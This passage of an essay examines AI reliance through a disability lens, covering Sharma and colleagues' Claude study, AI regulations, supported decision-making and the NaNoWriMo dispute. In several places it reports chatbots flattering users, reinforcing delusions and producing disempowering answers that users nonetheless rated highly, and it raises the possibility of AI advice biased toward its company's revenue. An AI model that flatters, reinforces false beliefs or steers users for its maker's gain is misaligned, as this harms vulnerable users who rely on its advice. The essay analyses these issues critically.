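| **Moderate** | Has difficulty functioning without AI, gets distressed when it is unavailable and takes many problems to it | Can walk a few steps, uses the wheelchair for most journeys and is upset when it breaks |
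| **Severe** | Cannot function without AI and has lost other support | Cannot get out of bed without the wheelchair and has nobody to help while it is being repaired |

The problem for the wheelchair users near the bottom of the table is the repair service. Nobody would try to move them up the table by encouraging them to use their wheelchairs less. A spare would make them much safer, although they would still have difficulty functioning without a wheelchair.

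Sharma and colleagues have a good reply, which is that reliance is not itself disempowerment. They measured it only because they thought the two might go together, and conversations that showed more reliance did have more potential for disempowerment. It also makes sense to watch dependence on a chatbot more closely than dependence on a wheelchair, because a chatbot can flatter its user or tell her to leave her husband.

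However, an association across all users may not hold for people who use AI as an aid. Some people may rely on Claude because they are in crisis, and the crisis may also make them easier to mislead. If so, there is no reason to expect the same risk in a calm engineer with ADHD who relies on it as much. Claude also rated both reliance and disempowerment from the same transcript, so it might have rated both high when a conversation seemed worrying in general.

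The scale also combines three things that can vary separately: how much a person would lose without the AI, how they feel about losing it, and what other support they have. A student who could easily manage without AI might panic whenever he reaches his message limit. Someone else might be unable to run her household without it but feel calm because her brother would step in. Putting both on one scale hides that they need different things.

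The researchers published their rating instructions so that others could compare chatbots from different companies. A company that treated a lower dependence score as a sign of a healthier product could lower its score by making the product less useful to the people who need it most.

### "My brain cannot hold structure alone"

Sharma and colleagues grouped 3,850 conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance and had an AI summarise each group. One summary of severe cases describes people who consulted Claude about medical, legal, family and everyday matters, in conversations of 40 to more than 300 exchanges. It includes statements such as "my brain cannot hold structure alone" and "should I shower or eat first". Some dismissed other help, including therapy that "never fixed it for six years". They also worried about running out of messages.

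On one reading, these people are describing an impairment and the aid they use for it. The autistic users in earlier studies also had trouble starting and organising tasks, and for someone like them, deciding whether to shower or eat first can be an obstacle. Six years of unsuccessful therapy is a good reason to try something else. It is sensible for a person who can't get through the morning without messaging an AI to worry about a message limit, just as a wheelchair user might worry about a flat battery. The company sets the limit, so part of this distress is a reaction to the company's terms.

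The other reading is that these people are in serious trouble and the AI may be making it worse. The summary also includes the statement "I can not make a decision and just cry". Users asked what to do before virtually every action, and some avoided other help even when Claude recommended it. They kept returning after saying they meant to act on their own, which suggests they didn't endorse their reliance. A personal assistant carries out the employer's decisions, but someone who asks what to do each time may not be making any.

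The study can't settle which reading is right. It doesn't identify any of these people as disabled, and its quotations are illustrative rather than exact. Each summary also combines many conversations, so the person who couldn't hold structure may not be the one who was crying. Both readings could also be true of one person, since an autistic woman can become depressed and a depressed man can lose the ability to plan. Even the wish to act alone is ambiguous, because it may come only from shame about needing help.

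Knowing what people did after the conversations would help show whether the AI was functioning as an aid. It probably was if someone then showered, ate and went to work, but probably wasn't if they spent the morning asking further questions. The researchers couldn't follow people from one conversation to the next, and they recommend interviews and studies of use over time.

Cutting these users off would be a bad response on either reading, because people who use Claude as an aid would lose it and people in crisis would lose what might be their only support that day. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the person's other support had collapsed, and in most of the rest it had gaps. The researchers add that in an acute crisis, immediate safety should come before empowerment.

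### What users' ratings show

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down, the researchers found that users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations higher. This is a concern because companies train models on such ratings. The finding is limited because users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Users who had visibly acted against their values, or made judgements that weren't their own, gave lower ratings than average and often expressed regret. Those who had come to believe something false gave higher ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

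The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest didn't change the rate of such answers much. Training may therefore be less harmful than raw user ratings suggest, but Anthropic can't count on it to solve the problem.

### The EU's ban on exploiting disability

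Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban, which has applied since February 2025, covers systems whose aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

This comes closer to the disability critique than a dependence scale does, because it restricts what companies do and lets disabled people rely on AI as heavily as they like. It also resembles the idea of hostile scaffolding. A company that designed a planning app to exploit the impulsiveness of people with ADHD and led them into ruinous spending would probably break the law. Showing that it meant no harm wouldn't help, since the effect is enough.

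But the ban in Article 5(1)(b) doesn't cover most of the power that makes dependence dangerous. A company that withdraws an aid may seriously harm its users without distorting their behaviour, so the ban would probably not have helped people who lost GPT-4o. Goodin's conditions for exploitation include having no other supplier, whereas the ban applies to vulnerabilities that come from a person's age, disability or situation. A non-disabled person who depends on a single supplier could be just as exposed to exploitation.

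Companies may also try to avoid liability by offering disabled people less. A provider might decide that the safest way to avoid exploiting users with intellectual disabilities is to keep them off its service. The ban doesn't require this, and it would be a poor way to protect them.

### California's SB 243

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for certain purposes, such as customer service or productivity. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

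The law doesn't define unhealthy dependence or limit how much adults may rely on a chatbot, so a disabled adult can talk to a companion all day without having to explain why. The break reminders use time as a rough sign of risk, which could be wrong for a disabled sixteen-year-old who uses a companion to stay calm through a long hospital visit. But a reminder is easy to ignore, and there is a stronger case for protecting people who are still learning what they want than for protecting adults.

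Practical dependence often carries a greater risk of capture than emotional dependence. A woman might get over losing a chatbot she was fond of much sooner than she could replace the one that organised her medication. The exclusion for productivity tools instead follows a common assumption that dependence is a worry only when it is emotional.

### China's draft measures on human-like AI

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. It went further than California's law in supervising adults. Under the draft, providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, step in if they found extreme emotions or addiction, and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use.

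Other parts of the draft barred providers from making it a design goal to replace human contact or create addiction, and required them to let users leave easily. Providers that withdrew a service had to handle the withdrawal properly, for example by giving advance notice. These duties would help both people who are content to rely on a companion and people who are trying to give one up.

The duty to assess dependence is more troubling because a company has to monitor people's emotions closely to carry it out, which gives it more information about the users it could most easily exploit. The company would also have to decide whether a disabled man who talks to an AI companion for six hours is addicted or just has few other people to talk to. If it wrongly decides he is addicted, he may lose that companionship.

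### How the disability critique would change these tests

The following changes are inferences from the disability critique, and nobody has tested them as a package.

A dependence scale could separately rate what a person would lose without the AI, how distressed they are and what other help they have. It could also rate how much control they have, based on whether they can refuse a change, get a mistake corrected and move to another supplier. Researchers can't learn all of this from a transcript, so they would have to ask users and examine the company's terms. Separate ratings would be harder to calculate than a single score, but they would distinguish a person who needs a therapist from one who needs a backup for the AI.

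Researchers could also find the cause of someone's distress by asking whether guaranteed access to the aid would relieve it. A wheelchair user who dreads a breakdown will worry less if she has a spare. A man who fears losing his planner should relax if he knows he can keep it for years. If he still feels compelled to check it every few minutes, fear of losing it wasn't the problem. This test wouldn't work for everyone, because a person can be both afraid of losing an aid and addicted to it, but it would be better than treating all distress as a symptom of unhealthy reliance.

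Companies would compare a user's life with the AI to the life that user would have without it, rather than to the life of someone who never needed it. Without ChatGPT, the housebound woman who talks only to it may have no one to talk to. Encouraging her to see friends helps only if she has friends who can visit. A model could ask what she wants and help her look for company without repeatedly telling her she should have some.

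The critique would most change what follows from a high score. Most of these norms treat severe dependence as a reason to reduce a person's reliance. The critique implies that it is also a reason to increase the company's obligations, because someone who can't function without a product has the most to lose from a sudden update or a higher price. If a company can identify such users well enough to steer them towards other help, it can also give them longer notice before it retires a model.

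Critics could fairly object that these changes would make it easier for people to excuse a harmful habit by calling it an aid. Asking for a diagnosis would reduce that risk, but people would again have to prove their disability to a technology company. It would be fairer to look at how people's lives are going, such as whether they eat, sleep, meet their obligations and do what they decided to do. AI users who struggle with these things may need help whether or not they are disabled, but nobody whose life is going well should have to prove that they could manage alone.

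## Who should decide which reliance is acceptable

Someone has to judge whether an AI user's life is going well. A man who plans every hour with a chatbot may think he is doing well, while his psychiatrist disagrees and the company that sells the chatbot wants him to keep paying. Disabled people's organisations and governments also have reasons to want a say.

### The user

The best argument for leaving the decision to users is that they know what they want the help for and have to live with the results. Disabled activists make a political version of this argument with the slogan "nothing about us without us". Lagphase's essay *Nothing About Us Without Us* credits James Charlton's 1998 book of the same name with popularising it. Charlton traced disabled people's oppression to powerlessness and dependency, and thought the only remedy was for them to represent themselves and run their own lives.

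The "us" in the slogan can mean each disabled person or disabled people as a group, and the two may disagree. An organisation could campaign against a chatbot that one of its members depends on.

Users also have a claim to be believed. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker described two ways of wronging people as sources of knowledge. In testimonial injustice, prejudice makes a listener believe a speaker less than they should. A doctor commits it if he assumes autistic people lack insight and so ignores an autistic woman who says ChatGPT helps her. In hermeneutical injustice, people struggle to explain their own experience because their society has no good words for it. Someone who has only heard heavy AI use called "addiction" or "laziness" may describe a useful aid in those terms.

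Fricker's account doesn't require anyone to believe everything a user says. If the doctor doubts the woman because she has stopped eating since she began using ChatGPT, his doubt is based on evidence rather than prejudice.

### Article 12 and a person's will and preferences

Article 12 of the UN disability convention recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. *General comment No. 1* (2014), by the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, defines legal capacity as the ability to hold rights and duties and to exercise them, for example by signing a lease or refusing an operation. Mental capacity is decision-making skill, which varies between people and can change with their circumstances. The Committee holds that a state may not remove someone's legal capacity because they lack mental capacity.

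States have usually removed legal capacity on the basis of a diagnosis, a decision that looked bad, or a test of whether the person could understand and weigh the relevant information. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects all three grounds. It objects to the test because officials apply it in a discriminatory way to disabled people, and because it assumes that an assessor can accurately judge how someone's mind works.

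Norms on relying on AI could repeat these mistakes. A company might treat an ADHD diagnosis or long hours of use as a sign of unhealthy reliance. The test of what a person would endorse on reflection can also become a test of mental capacity if a company uses it to overrule people who have trouble explaining their choices.

When nobody can find out what a person wants, even after a serious effort, the Committee wants others to act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's "best interests". One example is the woman with a severe intellectual disability who gets an AI to play music by making a certain sound. A guardian acting in her best interests might replace the music with language exercises, while someone interpreting her preferences would keep the music if she turned away from the exercises.

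Critics reply that somebody still has to decide for a person in a coma. That is true, but under the Committee's standard, whoever decides must ask what the patient would want rather than what would be good for the patient. The standard gives less guidance about someone who has never been able to express a preference, because a relative's interpretation may then be little more than the relative's own opinion.

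The Committee also wants states to abolish guardianship, and many have not. In 2025 it expressed concern about the large number of disabled people under guardianship in Finland, according to a compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025). Article 12 binds states rather than companies, so a chatbot that nags its users about relying on it doesn't breach the convention. But the principle that people have a right "to take risks and make mistakes" is a good reason for a company not to design one.

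### How supported decision-making works

The Committee would replace guardianship with supported decision-making, in which a disabled person gets help to make a decision but remains the one who makes it. A supporter therefore differs from a personal assistant, who mainly carries out decisions the person has already made. Texas became the first American state to recognise formal agreements of this kind in 2015. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0663* revises that state's version from 1 January 2027. An agreement there will work roughly as follows:

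1. The person chooses one or more adults they trust and lists the areas in which they want help, such as money, health or housing.
2. They and the supporters sign the agreement in front of two witnesses, and the supporters complete a training course.
3. When a decision comes up, a supporter gathers information and explains the options and their consequences.
4. The person decides. The supporter may not decide for them.
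5. The supporter helps them tell a bank, doctor or landlord what they have decided.

For example, a woman who finds long documents hard to follow might ask her cousin to help her choose between two flats. The cousin reads both leases, explains that the cheaper flat has no lift, and visits both flats with her. If she picks the more expensive one because she likes the view, the cousin helps her sign the lease. She can end the arrangement with her cousin at any time, even by tearing up their agreement.

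Most support is less formal than this. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network's *Supported Decision-making* explains that people can get help without signing anything, but that a doctor or bank may want to see a form before believing that a disabled person is making their own decision. So the form partly protects people against testimonial injustice.

A supporter can also abuse this trust. In *Legislating Supported Decision-Making*, Kohn (2021) argues that American laws on the practice have been counterproductive and expose disabled people to exploitation. If the cousin owned one of the flats, she could steer the woman towards it while appearing only to explain the leases. To protect the person's safety and wellbeing, Illinois law lets a court suspend or end an agreement. The law also suspends agreements while a medical evaluation finds that the person lacks capacity, although the Committee holds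 that support should never depend on such assessments.

*A Real Bucket of Worms*, a study of people with dementia and their relatives, reports that a substantial group preferred to delegate some or all of their decisions to people they trusted. Like Peter, who lets an AI decide nearly everything, they may be exercising control by choosing who decides.

### Whether an AI could be a supporter

An AI can't be a supporter under the Illinois law, because a supporter must be an adult who signs the agreement. But it could do much of a supporter's work. It could put a letter about benefits into plain language, list the possible replies and explain them at any hour, as many times as needed. This could matter most to people who have no relative or friend to ask. The Committee wants states to create support for isolated people and make it available at little or no cost.

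The difficulty with having an AI as a supporter is loyalty. Illinois's model agreement commits a supporter to act "loyally and without self-interest" and to avoid conflicts of interest. An AI may have no interests of its own, but the company that trains it does. Suppose a man asks his AI whether to cancel his subscription, or whether to join a club that meets on evenings when he usually talks to it. The company earns more if he keeps paying, and he can't tell whether this has affected the answer.

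Human supporters have interests too. A brother who lives rent-free in his sister's house has a stake in whether she sells it. An AI's bias may be easier to detect than his, since researchers can give the AI the same invented decision thousands of times. But the sister's friends know where he lives and can take that into account, while few users know what a company rewarded during training. A bias in one model also affects everyone who consults it.

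The Committee also wants other people to be able to check who a supporter is and challenge what they do, which is hard if a company can change the supporter overnight. The Committee's signs of undue influence include deception and manipulation, but they don't obviously include flattery. An AI that praises every plan its user suggests may be a bad supporter without frightening or deceiving anyone.

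Another problem would arise if the same AI also judged the user's capacity. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* found that language models' recommendations on written cases agreed substantially with those of medical boards. The models did worse on borderline cases, where assessors have to consider less restrictive alternatives. Even if such tools are useful, a woman who asks an AI to explain a form should not have to fear that a court will treat the conversation as evidence that she can't manage her affairs.

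For now, an AI is best used as a tool within supported decision-making, alongside a person who can notice if its advice is poor. People could reasonably use it without that person for everyday choices in which the company that makes it has no stake, but they need someone else when the decision is about the AI itself.

### Crises, delusions and children

The strongest objection to leaving everything to users is that some can't currently judge how the AI is affecting them. A man who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts may be delighted with a chatbot that agrees, but he can't tell whether it is making the delusion worse. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had come to believe something false.

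The Committee holds that others must respect a disabled person's decisions at all times, including in a crisis, and that states must abolish forced psychiatric treatment. Scholten, Gieselmann and colleagues argue in *Psychiatric Advance Directives* (2019) that this position can defeat people's own wishes. An advance directive records how someone wants to be treated in a future mental health crisis. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder writes while well that doctors should treat her during her next manic episode even if she objects. If her objection then overrides the directive, she won't get the treatment she asked for.

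Many people want this kind of control. In a survey of 1,011 American mental health patients that Scholten and colleagues describe, between 66 and 77 percent would have liked to complete a directive with help, but only 4 to 13 percent had one. In several other studies, which covered 402 directives, no patient used one to refuse psychiatry altogether, as critics worry patients would. Most people expressed preferences among treatments or hospitals.

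AI users could make similar arrangements. Someone in Elyn Saks's position, for example, might tell a chatbot to stop helping with business plans after several nights without sleep. Few people would set this up unprompted. In a trial with 469 patients, 61 percent of those offered help completed a psychiatric directive, compared with 3 percent of the control group. A company that wanted people to use such a feature would therefore have to offer it and guide them through setting it up.

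Directives don't help people in their first crisis. In that case, it makes sense to let someone else step in briefly, provided the reason is a danger the person stepping in can describe, not just heavy use.

The convention treats disabled children differently from adults. Their best interests remain a primary consideration, and adults must give their views weight according to age and maturity. The Committee adds that their wishes deserve the same respect as other children's. So a fifteen-year-old who speaks through an AI may need a parent's permission for some things, but no more than her classmates do.

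### Clinicians

Clinicians are the obvious people to step in. A psychiatrist can recognise mania, has seen how episodes usually end, and owes the patient duties that a technology company doesn't.

The main objection to letting clinicians decide is that professionals have a history of deciding what independence should mean for disabled people, as Oliver and Reindal described. Clinicians also see an unrepresentative group of AI users. They may treat a man in hospital whose chatbot reinforced his delusion, but a woman who uses one to run her household has no reason to mention it to a psychiatrist.

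A defender can reply that people can use doctors' knowledge of psychosis without accepting their views on how to live. This is right, and it suggests that clinicians have special authority on whether someone is in danger and what would reduce that danger, but not on whether a safe and contented person should write their own emails.

### AI companies and the people they consult

AI companies can act faster than anyone else because they can detect a worrying conversation as it happens and change how a model responds to millions of people. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people out of 800 million. No health service could review that many conversations each week. But because such cases are so rare, OpenAI can't catch most of them without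 also flagging some people who are well.

The objection to letting companies decide is that they have money at stake either way. They may encourage reliance because it brings in subscriptions, or discourage it because they fear lawsuits. Either could be bad for a disabled user.

Consulting outsiders is only a partial answer, and it matters whom a company consults. For its work on distress and emotional reliance, OpenAI had help from more than 170 clinicians in its network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. They wrote ideal responses, rated the model's answers or advised on the approach. OpenAI names no disabled people's organisation in its account of this work, though it may have heard from some in other ways.

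One of OpenAI's sample conversations shows what such organisations could add. A user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model replies that it is there to add to the good things people offer and that the user deserves connection with others too, then asks what makes talking to it easier. A clinician might approve of this. But a user who types two words a minute could answer that the AI waits for them to finish and people don't. The useful next step would then be to help them get others to wait, not to remind them about human connection.

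OpenAI's wider rules come mainly from its staff. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of people have written parts of the text, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. The public can send feedback, which has led to many changes, but outsiders don't take part in approving it.

*Definition drives design* (Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues, 2022) explains why feedback may come too late. It compares AI systems designed for the same job under different models of disability. A system based on the medical model might search a person's records for diagnoses, while one based on the social model would search for limitations and barriers around the person. By the time disabled people comment on the results, the designers have already decided what counts as the problem. Similarly,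 an organisation that comments on a chatbot's wording can't do much about a definition of unhealthy reliance that the company adopted a year earlier.

### Disabled people's organisations

Disabled people's organisations could help decide from the start which reliance is acceptable. Because they hear from many users, they can notice when an update has broken the same task for hundreds of people who each thought they were alone. They can also bargain with a company that would ignore any one customer. The Committee already requires states to consult disabled people closely, through such organisations, on laws and policies about legal capacity. Extending this consultation to companies' rules about reliance would be a natural step.

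The main objection to consulting disability organisations is that none of them represents all disabled people. The social model's best-known early statement covered only physical impairments, and many people who use AI to cope with ADHD have never joined a disability group. An organisation might also depend on donations from the company it is supposed to hold to account. These are reasons to consult several organisations, including ones run by people with intellectual disabilities, and to make them publish their funding sources, rather than to keep consulting only clinicians, who represent disabled people even less. Even wide consultation won't produce a view of AI that all disabled people share.

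### The NaNoWriMo dispute

In 2024, NaNoWriMo, an American nonprofit that ran an annual challenge to write a 50,000-word novel in a month, announced that it would neither support nor condemn writing with AI. According to 404 Media's *NaNoWriMo Says Condemning AI Is ‘Classist and Ableist’*, it added that "categorical condemnation" of AI had "classist and ableist undertones". In a passage that Matesic quotes in *This NaNoWriMo AI Controversy Is Shaking the Book World*, the nonprofit rejected the idea that all writers should be able to do certain things independently. That objection is close to the disability critique of self-sufficiency.

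Many writers were furious, including disabled ones. The Week's *A national writers nonprofit is the latest front in the war* quotes the fantasy author C. L. Polk, who is disabled, objecting that the statement implied "disabled people don't have what it takes to create art". Daniel José Older, one of four people who resigned from NaNoWriMo's writers' board, accused the organisation of using the language of justice to shield business, and pointed out that one of its sponsors, ProWritingAid, sold generative AI. NaNoWriMo then revised the statement. In the version quoted in File 770's *Pixel Scroll 9/2/24* (2024), it called AI too large a category to endorse or reject as a whole, and acknowledged that some uses conflicted with its values.

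Other disabled writers have defended AI. In Trevs Magazine's *Assistive, not generative* (2026), a student who openly used AI to write the article describes such tools as infrastructure that disabled students relied on for years under the name of accessibility software. In Tech Policy Press' *How AI Gave Me Access*, a writer with cerebral palsy recalls being unable to lift law books and eventually being allowed by professors to use online databases instead. But the zine *Disability, Technoethics, and Power*, also on grounds of disability justice, argues that generative AI's supposed benefits help nobody, disabled or not, and asks readers whether they are prepared to refuse it.

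*On AI and Accessibility*, published by Authors Publish, agrees with parts of both sides. It complains that the backlash against AI has made some writers more openly ableist, and that magazines ban AI writing without defining it, so a disabled writer who uses a grammar checker could break the rules. But it also says generative AI has made grammar checkers worse, because many of their new suggestions weaken the writing.

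NaNoWriMo was right that needing help with a manuscript is nothing to be ashamed of and that a ban on all AI could exclude some disabled writers, but it was wrong to treat condemnation of AI as a judgement on people who need help. Someone who objects that companies trained models on novels without permission isn't claiming that a dyslexic author should manage alone. Polk's point also holds, because a disabled writer may need help with spelling but not with imagination. The year before, NaNoWriMo had drawn a sensible line when it welcomed AI as an aid but pointed out that having ChatGPT write the whole novel would defeat the purpose.

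### When non-disabled people can use the argument

Parts of the disability argument apply to everyone. If needing help isn't in itself a harm, then it isn't one for non-disabled programmers who can no longer work without AI. They can also demand control over the tool on the same grounds as anyone else. Letting them use it may even help disabled people, because nobody has to disclose a diagnosis to use a tool that is open to everyone.

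Other parts of the critique apply only to people who would otherwise be excluded. A dyslexic student may have a claim to use AI in a history exam because the exam would otherwise test her reading instead of her knowledge of history. A classmate can't make the same claim just because he finds reading dull. If he tries, teachers may become suspicious of every request, including hers.

People who use the argument on others' behalf should be more careful. Art Crime Archive's *Accessibility or Exploitation?* argues that defending AI art by pointing to disabled people contradicts the principle of presuming competence, which means assuming that a disabled person is capable unless there is good reason to think otherwise. One check is whether the argument works without mentioning disabled people. If it does, there is no need to mention them. Otherwise, whoever is making it should be able to show that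 the disabled people concerned want what it defends. Companies that sell AI should be especially careful to meet this standard.

### The state

Only the state can force a company to do something it doesn't want to do, such as give six months' notice or set aside money for repairs. It can also apply the same rule to every company, so that those that treat dependent users well aren't at a disadvantage.

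But states have often used their power against disabled people, most obviously through guardianship. They can misuse AI too. In 2016, as lagphase describes, Arkansas used an algorithm to set people's hours of home care, and nearly half of recipients had sudden and dramatic cuts. A state that judged whether citizens relied too much on chatbots would also need to know what those citizens told the chatbots.

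The best reply is to limit what the state decides. It can regulate the power companies have over their users without judging anyone's habits. For example, an inspector can enforce a notice period by reading a company's announcements, without reading its customers' conversations.

### Dividing the authority

Each candidate is good at some of these decisions and bad at others, so it makes sense to divide them:

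- Users judge whether their own reliance is good for them.
- Disabled people's organisations help set standards for design and for keeping products available.
- The state prevents and punishes capture.
- Clinicians act in crises.

Companies would carry out these decisions and explain publicly how. Nobody has tried the whole arrangement, but some hard cases show where it would work and where it would need changes.

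Dividing decisions among the user, organisations and a regulator works well when, for example, a provider wants to retire the AI model that organises a woman's medication. She decides whether she needs a replacement. Organisations have already helped set the notice period and the format in which she can take her records elsewhere, and the regulator fines the company if it ignores these requirements. If the model turns out to be dangerous to other people, the regulator can allow a faster withdrawal.

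The division works less well for a man in a manic episode, because no clinician is present when he opens the chatbot. The company's software would apply rules that clinicians had helped to write, and it would sometimes be wrong. Its powers should therefore be small and temporary. It could stop agreeing with his delusion, tell him why and offer a way to reach a person. If he is blind, it should keep reading his mail to him, because he still needs that help. He should also be able to appeal to a human if the software is wrong, for example if he is a novelist and it has mistaken his plot for a delusion.

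Disabled people's organisations can also come into conflict with their own members. Suppose an autistic people's organisation wants chatbots to stop making blunt emails sound non-autistic, because this encourages masking, but one of its members needs the feature to keep her job. If the organisation could ban the feature, she would still have other people deciding for her, only a different group. The organisation should be able to require companies to offer certain options, such as a setting that keeps the writer's own style, but it should not be able to restrict what she uses.

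The hardest case is someone who is unhappy with their reliance but in no immediate danger, like the people in Sharma and colleagues' study who asked Claude what to do before almost every action. As the users, they should decide, but they find making decisions difficult. Treating this as a crisis would let clinicians decide for them for months or years. Leaving them alone with the chatbot would respect a choice they may not feel they have made. Supported decision-making fits them better. A person they trust could help them work out which decisions they want to make themselves, and they could then tell the AI to stop answering questions about those.
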